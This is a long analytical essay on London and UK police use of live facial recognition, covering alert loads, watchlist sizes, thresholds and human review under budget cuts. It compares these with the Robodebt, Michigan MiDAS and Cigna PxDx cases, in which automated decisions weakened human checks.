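Alerts in London haven't clearly outpaced the officers responding to them yet. On the last two days of August, apparently for the Notting Hill Carnival, the Met ran four sites at once and got 97 alerts on the first day and 124 on the second. The register lists only one of those 221 as true but unconfirmed, which probably means that officers believed the alert but didn't reach the person. However, a carnival has far more police nearby than an ordinary high street. Over the eight months there were about 37 such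 alerts, or 1.6% of the total. If alerts start to come faster than officers can respond, that percentage should rise.

A shortage of officers could improve the operator's review of alerts. An operator with three alerts and one free team has to choose between them, and if they choose by how alike the faces are, they will pass over the doubtful matches. But the operator might reasonably choose by the seriousness of the offence instead. Then a passer-by who slightly resembles a man wanted for rape will be stopped ahead of a shoplifter who is certainly the right person.

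A shortage of time would do more harm in the street. Shaun Thompson's stop lasted almost half an hour, and according to Biometric Update, the watchlist photograph was of his brother. Officers need time to tell such similar-looking people apart. If another alert is waiting, they may be quicker to let the person go, or to demand fingerprints and threaten arrest.

### Longer watchlists and lower thresholds

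A longer watchlist produces more alerts, but how many more depends on who is on it. False alerts grow with the number of comparisons:

expected false alerts = faces scanned × faces on the watchlist × chance that two different people match

Doubling a watchlist doubles the false alerts, but it doubles the correct ones only if the added people are as likely to walk past the cameras as those already listed. If a force doubled Croydon's watchlist by adding people who live hundreds of miles away, officers would get about twice as many false alerts and hardly any more correct ones.

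The available comparisons roughly fit this. Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation* puts Western Australia's list at about 4,000 people and London's at 17,000 or more. Croydon, in London, had about three times as many alerts per face as Western Australia. But Surrey got only one alert for every 10,000 faces, a lower rate than Western Australia's, with a list about twice as long, at roughly 7,900 people. The alert rate depends on the town as well as the list, and the software settings may also have differed.

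The Met's watchlists grew from about 16,800 faces in early January to 18,700 at the end of August. The force calls each list bespoke, but on the same day the lists for different boroughs were almost the same length. On 6 January, the list for Ilford had 16,843 faces and the list for Harrow, on the opposite side of London, had 16,834. The similar lengths suggest, but don't prove, that the Met uses one list for the whole city with a few local changes.

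Nobody can be checking a list of that size by hand. Looking at 18,000 entries for ten seconds each would take 50 hours, and the Met draws up every list within 24 hours of the deployment. The police depend on their databases to know who is still wanted, which is why they stopped a man in Romford in 2019 whose case was already over. In Croydon between January and March, 57 of the 161 alerts ended in no action, while only one was a false match. The register doesn't show how many of those 57 came from out-of-date entries.

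Lower thresholds would add far more work than longer watchlists would. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time* (2025) reports 2,554 wrong alerts at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff. Spending a minute on every alert there would have taken about 44 hours, more than it would take for all the Met's alerts from January to August 2026. Old software and poor photographs explain much of that, but almost all the alerts at Soho and Romford in the Met's early trials also scored below today's threshold.

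A force in that position would run short of operators as well as street officers. Its operators would also have to start rejecting most alerts, after learning under a strict threshold that accepting an alert is nearly always right.

### If the cameras ran without officers nearby

The Met could drop its rule about officers being present without breaking a facial recognition law, because Britain doesn't have one. Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) explains that the force works under its own policy and a patchwork of general laws, although the government has promised legislation. The Met has given no sign of wanting to drop the rule, and repeated it to LBC when asked about Oxford Street. But it has a financial incentive to do so, because Croydon's cameras ran for about 101 hours in six months, and equipment already on lamp posts costs little more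 to run all day.

If Croydon's cameras ran for 12 hours every day at the same alert rate, they would produce about 270 alerts a week. The whole six-month pilot probably produced about 310, judging by the share of alerts that led to an arrest.

Oxford Street would be busier still. In three deployments at Oxford Circus in 2026, the Met's cameras produced 28 alerts from about 131,000 faces, and officers made ten arrests. If cameras saw each of the street's half a million daily visitors once, those rates would give about 107 alerts and 38 arrests a day. One operator could judge the alerts in less than two hours. On the same assumptions as before, the stops and arrests would take about 176 officer-hours, or 22 officers working eight-hour shifts.

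The BBC reports a false alert rate of 0.0003% of faces. At that rate, one street would produce one or two false alerts a day, or over 500 a year. All the Met's deployments in the year to September 2025 produced ten false alerts.

Without 22 officers, most alerts would not lead to anyone being stopped. The Met could send a patrol car to the few that mattered most, but it would arrive after the person had walked on. It could also keep the rest as a record of where and when people on the list had been seen. An operator would approve each entry, but nobody would ask the person's name. The only check left would be the operator's review, which seems to have caught none of the nine errors in Western Australia.

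The published error rate would probably fall, because police usually confirm that an alert was false by talking to someone, and an alert that nobody follows up would be recorded as true and unconfirmed. A man who resembled a wanted burglar might pass the cameras every morning on his way to work, and the system would build a detailed but false record of the burglar's movements. He would have no reason to complain, because no officer would have stopped him.

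### Passing the alert to someone else

An operator in a van can call out to an officer standing beside it. With remote monitoring, they communicate over a network and probably by radio. Bedroq advertises a short delay between detection and the alert reaching an officer. A fast alert helps the officer find the person in the crowd, but its effect on the check depends on what the officer does while the operator is still reviewing the alert.

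If the officer has to wait for the operator's approval before making a stop, the operator is in the loop. If the alert goes to both at once and the operator can only call off the stop, the operator is on the loop and has to act before the officer reaches the person. In the Met's earlier trials, street officers who received alerts directly on their phones often made stops that staff in a nearby van had decided against. An operator watching several sites from miles away will find it harder to call an officer back.

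In its account of the Croydon pilot, the Met says that specialist officers and neighbourhood teams respond to alerts, but not which of the two arrangements they follow. The safer one would be easy to build, because the software could withhold the passer-by's picture from street officers until the operator had approved the alert. This would delay officers by a few seconds, and some wanted people would get away in that time. With a false alert rate of one in 180, a force might decide the delay isn't worth it. On a strict threshold that would be defensible, but the force should then stop describing the operator as the person who checks alerts before officers act.

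As in Kimberlee Williams's case, the officers who arrested Alvi Choudhury acted on another force's match: they were from Hampshire, and the match came from Thames Valley Police. Biometric Update reports that Thames Valley defended the arrest by saying its officers had made their own visual assessment first. Thames Valley later acknowledged in writing that bias in the technology might have caused the arrest, so its officers' assessment may not have removed that bias. A central control room serving many forces would create this situation many times a day, with officers acting on the judgement of someone they had never met.

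### Drones and video analytics

The Met's plans go beyond facial recognition. In a June speech quoted in Professional Security's *West End facial recognition welcomed*, Rowley described a city-wide drone network that would get pictures from the scene of an incident within minutes. He also said the force was using AI to search the huge amount of CCTV footage recorded across London.

Software that searches footage determines which parts an officer sees. Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, told the Police Federation that instead of officers crawling through CCTV for hours, "you'll get a match in seconds", LBC reports. This saves time but can remove context. An officer who watches six hours of video may notice that a suspect arrived after a window was already broken. If the officer sees only the ten seconds that the software selected, they can judge whether the face matches but won't know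 what the rest of the footage shows.

Rowley did not say that software would launch a drone before a person had looked at anything. If a force connected a drone to its live cameras so that this happened, it would solve the operator's worst problem. The drone could follow the passer-by while the operator took as long as necessary to compare the faces, and nobody would need to send officers a description before the comparison was finished. But a police drone would then be following someone because of the match alone, which is full automation even if an operator rejected the match two minutes later and the person never noticed the drone.

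## Police budgets and the claim that the technology supports officers

In June 2026, Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, announced the cameras for the West End and said of live facial recognition, "Crucially it is supporting officers - not replacing them." A year earlier, his force had announced in a single package that it was losing 1,700 officers and staff and would more than double its use of the technology.

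### Why the claim is plausible

A camera can't stop anyone, ask a question or make an arrest. The Metropolitan Police describes a case from February 2026 in which the Croydon cameras flagged a registered sex offender as he walked past. Officers checked whether he was obeying his court order and found that he was messaging a child under 16 and had indecent images on his phone.

Alerts also give officers more to do. POST counts 2,067 correct alerts from the Met's cameras in the year to September 2025, which led to 962 arrests. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* says that over a quarter of those arrests involved violence against women and girls. The other 1,100 or so correct alerts led to no arrest, but officers presumably had to deal with most of them too.

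Supporters add that software frees police time for other work. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifying someone from an image took about 14 days without the software and typically minutes with it. Identifying offenders that much sooner helps their victims and anyone they might have attacked in the meantime.

The 14-day figure is less informative about staffing, because it measures how long the identification took, not how long anyone worked on it. A detective probably circulated the picture and got on with other cases until somebody recognised the face. The software might have saved the force an hour or two of work per image. The two kinds of identification also differ in value. An officer's recognition of a man she has arrested before is good evidence, since people rarely mistake a face they know, while the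 software produces a lead that somebody still has to corroborate.

### What "replace" can mean

A machine can replace an officer by making the decision or by taking the officer's job. It can also leave the officer in the job, making every decision but putting less effort into each one.

Suppose a force has ten people checking matches, and each of them has six minutes per match. The force keeps all ten and triples the number of matches, so each reviewer now has two minutes. A person still approves every match and nobody has lost a job. The force can truthfully say that the software supports its reviewers, although two-thirds of the effort behind each decision has gone. (Some health insurers have kept a doctor's signature on software-prepared decisions in much this way.)

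Rowley's statement fits how the Met works now if "replacing" means taking over officers' decisions or eliminating their posts. Officers decide whom to stop, and the Met has not said that cameras allowed it to cut any jobs. His statement doesn't cover how much effort officers put into each decision.

Reducing officers' work isn't always harmful. Nobody should have to leaf through a million custody photographs, and the operator in Croydon has minutes to spare between alerts. But time saved on searching and time saved on checking look the same in a productivity figure. In HMICFRS's announcement of its inspection findings, the inspector Kathryn Stone said that officers "no longer need to compare images manually and can get results in seconds". She probably meant that they no longer search by hand, because she also said that decisions must remain subject to human judgement. But a reviewer's job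 is to compare the images, and an investigator in a hurry could take her literally.

### Fewer officers and more deployments

The Met warned in April 2025 that it was £260 million short for the coming year. Its July restructuring covered the loss of 1,400 officers and 300 staff, and increased live facial recognition deployments from four a week over two days to as many as ten over five days, according to Computer Weekly's *Met Police to double facial recognition use amid budget cuts*.

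In the same package, the Met promised more people for the cameras. Biometric Update's *London police can use live facial recognition 10 times a week* quotes the Met as saying that "additional officers and staff" would support the expansion, and Rowley as calling the force "smaller but more capable". Because the force is shrinking, most of the additional people for one job have to come from another. The Independent's *Met Police set to increase use of facial recognition technology* reports several such moves. The West End neighbourhood team gained 80 officers, teams covering six robbery and theft hotspots gained 90, and the squad for protest-related crime grew from 48 to 63. The cuts removed the Royal Parks police and dedicated schools officers.

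The announced plan was to put more people on facial recognition, which is evidence for Rowley's claim. The effect on review depends on whether their number grew as fast as the work, and the Met hasn't said how many there were.

The deployments did increase, though not to ten a week. The table combines Garbett's yearly counts with the Met's register for 2026.

| Period | Live deployments | Average per week |
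|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 23 | 0.4 |
| 2024 | 180 | 3.5 |
| 2025 | 231 | 4.4 |
| January to August 2026 | 240 | 6.9 |

The Met lost more officers than it had announced. LBC's *Number of police officers sacked hits record high, figures show* gives Home Office figures of 33,293 full-time equivalent officers in March 2025 and 31,495 a year later, a fall of 1,798, or 5.4%.

More cuts seem to be on the way. Kommersant's *Скотленд-Ярд сокращает 1 тыс. сотрудников из-за дефицита бюджета*, a Russian newspaper's summary of a Daily Express story, describes a letter in which the Met's deputy commissioner said that the force would lose another 1,000 people, after losing about 3,300 in two years. The letter put the budget gap at about £450 million last year, £100 million this year and perhaps £125 million next year. The £450 million is far above the £260 million that Rowley gave, possibly because one of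 the figures was calculated before the Met had found some savings or extra funding. The Home Office replied that the Met would receive up to £4 billion this year, 4.7% more than last year, but the Met says this isn't enough.

Other forces are also short of money. International Business Times UK's *UK Police 'Retreating From Streets' as Chief Constables Warn Major Funding Crisis* (2026) reported in November that nine forces were seeking exceptional financial support. But London's loss of officers is not typical. According to LBC's figures, 34 of the 43 forces gained officers in the year to March 2026, and officer numbers outside London rose by about 1,230.

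### Which posts are easiest to lose

The government has promised 13,000 more people in neighbourhood policing by 2029. The National Audit Office's *Police productivity* (2025) explains that these can be police officers, community support officers or volunteer special constables. The promise is to fill neighbourhood roles, so a force can help meet it by moving an officer from a desk to a beat.

That seems to be happening. In the year to March 2026, the number of officers in neighbourhood roles rose by 3,814 while the total number of officers fell by 566, so the number in all other roles must have fallen by about 4,380. The Home Office told LBC that old rules had led forces to put thousands of officers into back-office jobs such as human resources and IT. Losing officers from those jobs would not harm review, but "all other roles" also includes detectives who follow up image searches and supervisors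 who read their files.

Nobody has shown that forces took officers away from comparing faces, but they have an incentive to do so. In November 2026 Rowley argued that policing had to choose between major reform and decline, and he gave "fewer bobbies on the beat" as the sign of decline, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Commissioner to warn policing is heading for failure without biggest overhaul* (2026). Residents notice when an officer disappears from the high street, but they won't notice if the person comparing two faces now has five minutes instead of 20.

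In the same speech, Rowley proposed merging the 43 forces into eight to ten regional ones, which he said would free thousands of roles by ending duplicated work. Merged forces could pool their best face matchers, which would most benefit small forces whose operators rarely see an alert. A merged force could also treat the review teams it inherits as duplicates and keep only one.

### Did the cuts cause the expansion?

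Computer Weekly reported that the Met would more than double its deployments "to cover the loss" of officers and staff. The Independent used almost the same words about the restructuring as a whole, which is a weaker claim. The Met said the extra deployments were meant "to drive up arrests of wanted offenders". In Big Brother Watch's *Met Police to double facial recognition deployments despite privacy concerns* (2025), campaigners criticise the force for cutting officers while investing in cameras, an objection that applies whether or not one caused the other.

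The cuts can't explain why the expansion began. Deployments rose almost eightfold between 2023 and 2024, and the number of officers in England and Wales reached its recent peak in March 2024. The technology has since spread to forces outside London, most of which were gaining officers at the time. Better software, a supportive government and a growing number of arrests are enough to explain much of the expansion.

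The cuts may still have sped up the expansion. Garbett quotes the Met's annual report on the technology, in which the force says that it "boosts productivity" and produces more arrests than the same resources could alone. A force that believes this has a reason to use the technology more when resources shrink. The former detective Mike Neville also told the New Statesman that people in the Met believe they can improve standards and save on manpower at the same time.

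An internal paper that weighed more deployments against keeping more officers would be better evidence of cause, but there may not be one. The mayor told Garbett that nobody had ever submitted a business case for live facial recognition, probably because the spending didn't count as new investment.

Cameras can't cover the loss of 1,400 officers, because they can't answer emergency calls, take statements or sit with a victim in court. They also need officers to run them. Daragh Murray, who observed the Met's early trials, told the New Statesman that a single deployment takes around 15 officers. If deployments last about four hours, as those in Croydon did, ten a week would need the time of roughly 16 full-time officers. At the 2025 average of 4.9 arrests per deployment, they would produce about 2,500 arrests a year, which is a good return on those officers' time.

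### The missing cost of a deployment

Murray had to estimate the number of officers because the Met won't give it. Garbett asked for the total since deployments began, an average, or the number at a deployment on a specific date. The Met said it could not provide exact figures because deployments were "dynamic". The mayor told her that the Met doesn't collate the costs or record the hours, because facial recognition supports wider policing operations. The only figure she obtained was a 2023 estimate of £500,000 for software and hardware. Garbett wants the Met to stop using the technology, but the refusals came from the Met and the mayor.

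The Met's explanation has some merit. If eight of the 15 officers would have been patrolling the same high street anyway, it would be wrong to count all 15 officers' time as work on the cameras. But the Met could publish the figures with and without those eight, and it can't expect people to accept a productivity claim without any figure for the work involved.

Murray estimates that a four-hour deployment uses about 60 officer-hours, or 12 for each arrest, not counting travel, preparation or time in custody. Whether this is efficient depends on the alternative. If two officers spend two hours visiting a wanted person's last known address and find the person one time in three, they also use 12 officer-hours per arrest. Visits would take less officer time than the cameras if they usually succeeded, and far more if they almost never did. The Met must have some idea how often such visits succeed.

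If people are the main cost, a force under financial pressure will look for ways to use fewer of them per deployment. It can send fewer officers to the street, which makes it harder to talk carefully with someone who was wrongly matched. It can also give each operator more sites to watch, but with more than about two Croydon-sized sites per operator, over one alert in ten would have to wait. Either change would make the technology look more productive without taking any decision away from a human.

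Money for cameras and staff can also come from different places. The New West End Company, which represents businesses in the area, said in the Metropolitan Police's June announcement that it was exploring funding opportunities with the force. A business group might help pay for cameras on its own streets, but it would be less likely to pay an operator's salary every year, or to pay for a detective in another borough to deal with the person caught.

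The same imbalance may arise nationally. The National Police Chiefs' Council's *Launch of PoliceAI, a new national centre for AI in policing* says the Home Office is funding 40 more live facial recognition units, which will triple capacity. Deploying all 40 on one day, with 15 officers each, would require 600 officers. A force that receives a van but can't spare 15 officers has to leave it unused, take officers off other duties or run it with a smaller team.

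### Six million hours

Ministers expect AI to save far more time in offices than on the street. PoliceAI is a new national centre that will test AI tools and help all 43 forces in England and Wales adopt them. In January, the NPCC's *AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker* (2026) described it as a £115 million centre and said the technology would do more than six million hours of work a year, equivalent to freeing up 3,000 officers.

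The centre itself costs less than the £115 million, which the Home Office's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI) factsheet* (2026) says covers a range of AI and automation projects. By the launch in June, the centre's share was £75 million of a three-year, £140 million programme, according to Police Professional's *Government says PoliceAI could save 6 million officer hours a year* (2026). The technology news site DIGIT reports that the government's plans include about £11.6 million for live facial recognition and £26 million for a national facial recognition system.

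In the Home Office's *Policing Minister on the launch of PoliceAI*, the minister promises at least six million hours "by the end of 2028", which sounds like a running total. But the comparison with 3,000 officers makes sense only if the figure is yearly, because it gives each officer 2,000 hours, or about 38 hours a week without a holiday. Officers also take leave, get ill and go on courses, so on that point the comparison understates how many officers the hours equal.

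It is optimistic to expect six million saved hours a year to put many more officers on patrol. Shared equally among the 145,886 officers in England and Wales, the saving comes to 47 minutes each per week. That would help those who spend evenings blacking out number plates, but a force can't combine 47 minutes from each of 50 officers into an extra officer on patrol. Some of the saved time will also belong to civilian staff, who do much of this paperwork. Even if every promised hour were saved, the gain across the whole country would be equivalent to fewer people than the Met alone has reportedly lost in two years, which is about 3,300.

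The best-supported part of the government's six-million-hour estimate is redaction, which means removing sensitive information from documents and recordings before others see them. The minister says redaction software could free up over a million hours a year once all forces use it, and the government had supported 26 forces by June. Lord Katz (2026), a minister, wrote to a fellow peer that such tools sometimes cut the work on video by up to 60%. The other five million hours have to come from elsewhere. According to the NPCC, large trials of tools that sort and summarise digital evidence will run in up to ten forces during 2026–27. The government therefore published its forecast before the trials that could test it.

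### When software prepares the case file

The tasks that ministers want to automate include some in which an officer might notice that a face match is wrong. Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans* lists analysing CCTV footage, producing case files and handling disclosure, which is the duty to give the defence material that could help its case.

A detective who watches only the clips that software selected may miss a shot of the burglar beside a door frame that shows he is far too short to be her suspect. If other software then summarises the material she kept, her supervisor won't learn about that shot either. Both may review the case carefully without seeing the evidence against the match.

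Software could also search a file for facts inconsistent with the suspect, such as height, a tattoo or a work rota, and might find things that a tired detective would miss. Whether software helps in this way depends on what police forces ask the tools to do and how they judge the trials. The minister has promised high-quality assessments of how well the AI performs. If these measure only hours saved and the accuracy of summaries, a tool that leaves out such facts could pass.

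The time that ministers expect AI to save would easily cover better checking. Police in England and Wales run more than 300,000 image searches a year. Spending ten extra minutes on each would take about 50,000 hours, which is less than 1% of the promised saving, or the working time of 25 officers. Corroboration would take longer. If one search in ten produced a lead and each lead got a full day of investigation, that would add 240,000 hours, or 4% of the saving. These are rough estimates, but if AI saves anything like as much time as ministers expect, it is hard to argue that police lack the time for careful review.

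Ministers want officers to spend the saved time on frontline policing. Katz wrote that the programme should let more officers focus on frontline duties, and the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said that technology would "get more officers on the streets". But if investigators get none of the saved time, stricter rules on corroboration may lead them to stop searching, as Detroit's detectives mostly did.

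### The images that people identified

Neville thinks the Met has misjudged what software can take over from people, and he asks why it is "pouring money into technology and not into staff". His freedom of information request showed that the force received 17,760 images of unidentified suspects between April 2024 and March 2025. It identified 10,431 of them, and the New Statesman reports that facial recognition software accounted for 2,126. People made the other 8,305 identifications, or about 80%.

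These figures are good evidence that software had not replaced people at this job. Without the people who identified suspects by eye that year, the Met would have lost four out of five identifications, unless the software had done more than it did.

The figures are weaker evidence about where to spend money. They don't include how many hours either method took, and 2,126 identifications in minutes could be a better use of time than 8,305 that took weeks. They also don't show which images each method got. If people dealt with the clearest pictures first and the software got the rest, 20% could be impressive. If the software went first, people identified faces that it couldn't, and Neville's case is stronger than he makes it sound. The 80% may also include identifications by local officers, not just specialists, who saw a picture in a bulletin and recognised someone they had dealt with for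 years.

The figures also don't cleanly separate software from people, because the Met's policy requires a trained user to accept a match before it goes to an investigator. The 2,126 software matches therefore presumably needed human reviewers too. The figures don't show how many of the 10,431 identifications were correct. Neville has a stake in the answer, but the Met could settle his question by publishing the hours and errors for both methods.

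### Has any force cut its reviewers?

No British force appears to have published how many reviewers it has per alert or search, and none has announced that it cut reviewers because the software had improved. The Met's announced losses included 300 civilian staff, but it is unclear from press reports whether any of them checked faces. The published information therefore isn't enough to tell whether budget cuts have weakened the check.

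Police forces seem to give checking little money or attention. The data protection regulator audited the Met and found that the force doesn't refresh its live facial recognition training or officially record who has completed it, Biometric Update reports. LBC reported that seven forces had not appointed anyone to audit their image searches. Neville complains that a force can put any officer through basic training and let them sign off a match. Budget cuts may not be the cause, since the police have neglected some of these things for years. But training, auditing and specialist review are easy to postpone because the cameras work without them.

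The phone pilot shifts review further towards ordinary officers, who judge the result themselves. When LBC asked Rowley whether he ultimately wanted every officer to have the app, he said, "let's see where the pilot phase takes us". If they all did, the Met would have more than 31,000 reviewers and could say that it had never had so many people checking matches, though most of them would do it rarely and between other jobs.

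A force could settle much of this by reporting each year how many hours its staff spent judging matches, how many matches they judged, and how many planted errors they caught. If matches doubled while the hours stayed the same and the reviewers caught as many errors as before, the software would have supported them, as Rowley says. If they caught fewer, the force would have replaced part of the human check with software, even though it had cut no staff.

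## Human checks in benefits and health insurance decisions

Police forces publish too little to show how budget cuts have affected officer review. Investigators have learned more about three organisations outside policing that reduced human checks to save money. Australia's welfare department and Michigan's unemployment agency used software to automatically accuse people of taking benefits they weren't owed. At Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, doctors still signed decisions, but company records suggest they hardly looked at them.

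### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services used to compare the income that benefit recipients declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. When the figures disagreed, a compliance officer contacted the recipient, examined the file and could demand details from the employer before deciding whether the recipient owed a debt. *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, passages from the official inquiry republished by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia, describes how the department replaced this check.

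The department had found 866,857 possible overpayments for the three financial years from mid-2010 to mid-2013. Officers had reviewed about 20,000 files for each year, and at that rate they would have needed more than 40 years to work through them all. In 2015 the government adopted a budget measure, later known as Robodebt, to pursue the possible overpayments mostly online. The inquiry called this change "critical to achieving the predicted savings" and said the aim was to reduce human involvement and preferably eliminate it.

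The department now told recipients to explain the discrepancy online. If they didn't reply or couldn't explain it, a computer spread the employer's figure evenly over a period, often the whole time the employer said they had worked there, and calculated a debt from the average. Officers had used averages before, but only in limited circumstances and often after the recipient had agreed that the average matched what they had earned.

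Income averaging works only if people earn the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that many benefit recipients don't. He says students are the least likely to, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight at a café for 13 fortnights, from July to December. She then stops work, claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight from January to June, and truthfully reports no earnings. The café keeps her on its books all year and tells the tax office that it paid her $13,000. The computer averages this over 26 fortnights, which gives $500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 (a simplified rule), the computer calculates that she should have received $300 a fortnight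 instead of $500. Although she owes nothing, she is charged a debt of $2,600 for the 13 fortnights, and the department's 10% penalty brings it to $2,860.

The café's total and the arithmetic were both correct. A compliance officer could have found the mistake by asking the café when it had paid the student. The student could have found it too, but she might have needed payslips from five years earlier, which nobody had told her to keep.

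Before the scheme reached full size, the department had pilot results suggesting that 60% of the planned cases would end in debts that were probably wrong because they relied on averages. But managers measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, and a wrong debt counted towards both unless somebody overturned it.

Some staff saw the errors but couldn't correct them. In January 2017 a whistleblower who worked in income reviews said that officers were not allowed to check the automated result against evidence the recipient or employer had already supplied. These officers had the skill to reject a wrong debt, and sometimes had the proof on file, but they lacked the authority. An official statement called the claims incorrect, but the department still introduced a manual check, which the inquiry took as a tacit admission that some of the claims were right. The department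 kept using averages, so the check did not fix the main fault.

*Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* dates heavy public criticism of the scheme to the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts on averaged income alone until November 2019. According to passages that Self Employed Australia reproduces, the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, and officials concealed critical information from that office. The government settled a later class action in 2020.

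The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts totalling A$1.751 billion. These figures show how many people an unlawful method affected before anyone stopped it, but not how many debts were wrong. The government cancelled every debt that relied even partly on averaging, so some of the 381,000 may have been overpaid benefits.

Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* describes Robodebt as part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.5 billion over five years. AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* gives a target of A$4.7 billion, probably because the government later extended the scheme to more years. AAP reports that the scheme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million.

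The predicted savings may have been unrealistic even if the arithmetic had been correct. The inquiry thought that the roughly 20,000 files that officers had already reviewed for each year had probably yielded most of the real overpayments. The department then extended its search to hundreds of thousands of remaining discrepancies and treated them as equally likely to reveal a debt.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

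Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency also used averages. In October 2013 it began using MiDAS, a computer system that identified suspected fraud and set penalties. University of Michigan (2024) lists the system's aims as improving efficiency, reducing fraud and raising revenue. Government Technology reports that the system ran without human backup until 7 August 2015 and judged cases dating back to 2007.

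The agency later reviewed its own findings, so decisions the computer made alone can be compared with those that involved staff. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* gives the numbers for the computer alone. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the numbers for cases involving staff, as an interim count from when the agency had reviewed about half of some 28,000 such cases.

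| Who made the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Findings reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Computer with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |

Findings made with staff involvement had a much lower error rate, 47.5% compared with 93%, but almost half were still wrong. Staff may not account for the whole difference, because the agency may also have sent them a different kind of case, such as those of claimants who had answered its questions. The agency didn't define "some level of staff involvement" in its announcement, and the phrase could cover anything from a single click to a full investigation.

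In 72% of the reversals, or about 4,950 cases, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter and concluded that they had worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. The federal Department of Labor later disallowed this method. Without those cases, the reversals would be only 13% of the findings reviewed.

So most of the errors probably didn't come from careless staff. If, under the agency's rule, someone who earned $6,000 in a quarter counts as having worked every week of it, even a careful employee will check the figure, find it correct and confirm the finding of fraud. A reviewer can catch only the errors that the process lets them see, and in Michigan the largest error was part of the rules.

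Staff needed information that the computer didn't have, the equivalent of corroboration in police work. In 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. In another 7.5%, it considered information that had arrived after the original decision. Together these account for about 1,550 reversed findings.

A reversed finding doesn't necessarily mean the claimant was innocent. Where the agency had averaged wages, it reversed the finding unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often didn't. Some of those claimants may have worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. But the agency was reviewing its own decisions when it confirmed the other 52.5%, so some of those findings may have been wrong.

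Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the 93% rate in December 2016 and quoted Congressman Sander Levin, who called for a review of every case. The University of Michigan's figure of about 40,000 people wrongly accused is roughly the number of people involved in all the cases the agency set out to review, including thousands whose fraud findings it confirmed. If the rest of the cases with staff involvement turned out like those reviewed by May 2017, about 34,000 of some 50,000 findings were wrong.

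The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in August 2015 and says that only trained staff now make them. A refund was due in 13% of the reversals it reported in 2017, and it had paid out $722,093. In many of the other reversals, it had never collected the penalty. Some of the people it accused sued and won a $20 million settlement about nine years after the automated findings ended.

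Restoring the human decision didn't end the complaints. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021) reports that the agency had cleared a woman of fraud but was still taking nearly $300 from her benefits every two weeks for an alleged debt of almost $2,600. A lawyer told the outlet that he received calls every day about problems similar to the old ones. Reviewing new accusations would not have caught the woman's problem, because the mistake was already in the agency's records.

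### Cigna's doctors

American health insurers can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary, but in many states a company doctor has to review the claim first. Usually a nurse screens it and then a doctor, whom Cigna calls a medical director, decides. Former executives told ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, that this process could cost a few hundred dollars for each denial. When a bill was that small, Cigna often found it cheaper to pay.

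More than a decade ago, Cigna introduced a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Staff drew up a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses that justified each one. If a claim's diagnosis wasn't listed for the test or treatment, the software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director to sign. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one said it took only 10 seconds to sign 50.

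Company documents show that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work in total, which one full-time doctor could finish in two and a half weeks. An article that PNHP, a doctors' campaign group, republished from ProPublica says that Cigna's target for another type of decision, approving treatment in advance, was four minutes. At four minutes each, the 300,000 denials would have taken 20,000 hours, or about 60 doctors working full time for the two months. (Some of Cigna's doctors complained that even four minutes was too short to do a good job.)

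In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and it went on to do so. It had been paying every claim for the test without review. Officials estimated that PxDx would reject about 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per rejection. If a full review cost even $200, reviewing those claims would have cost about $3.6 million, so rejecting them would save money only if nobody did the full review.

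Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received one of these denials for a $350 blood test that had found a vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier diagnosis, which would have been hard to make without a test. An independent doctor read his medical record and decided in his favour seven months after the test. Cigna expected only about 5% of people to appeal.

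Nobody has published how many PxDx denials were wrong. A hasty signature may not have harmed a patient whose claim fell outside the policy, so the number of rapid denials doesn't show how many were mistakes. Alan Muney, the doctor who helped develop the system, said it was designed to stop payment for unnecessary or even harmful care. He also said that manually reviewing each rejection would require hiring many more doctors.

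Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete" and said that the system speeds up payment for routine tests. It also said that PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm" (Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). Cigna adds that patients still get their care because the review happens after treatment, and that most pay nothing extra when it denies a claim. These are fair points about the harm, at least for patients whose doctors can't bill them for the balance, but Van Terheyden did receive a bill.

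In *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court document setting out both sides' positions, Cigna disputes the figure of 1.2 seconds. It says the medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim before they approved a denial. But the software had already compared the procedure with the diagnosis under the same policy. A doctor who repeated that comparison would nearly always get the same result, without knowing what was in the patient's file.

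### The lawsuits in 2026

Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in 2023. They argue that their health plans promised a decision by a medical director, and that California law requires licensed physicians, not computers, to decide whether care is medically necessary. Cigna replied that its doctors used the computer system, so a medical director had made each decision.

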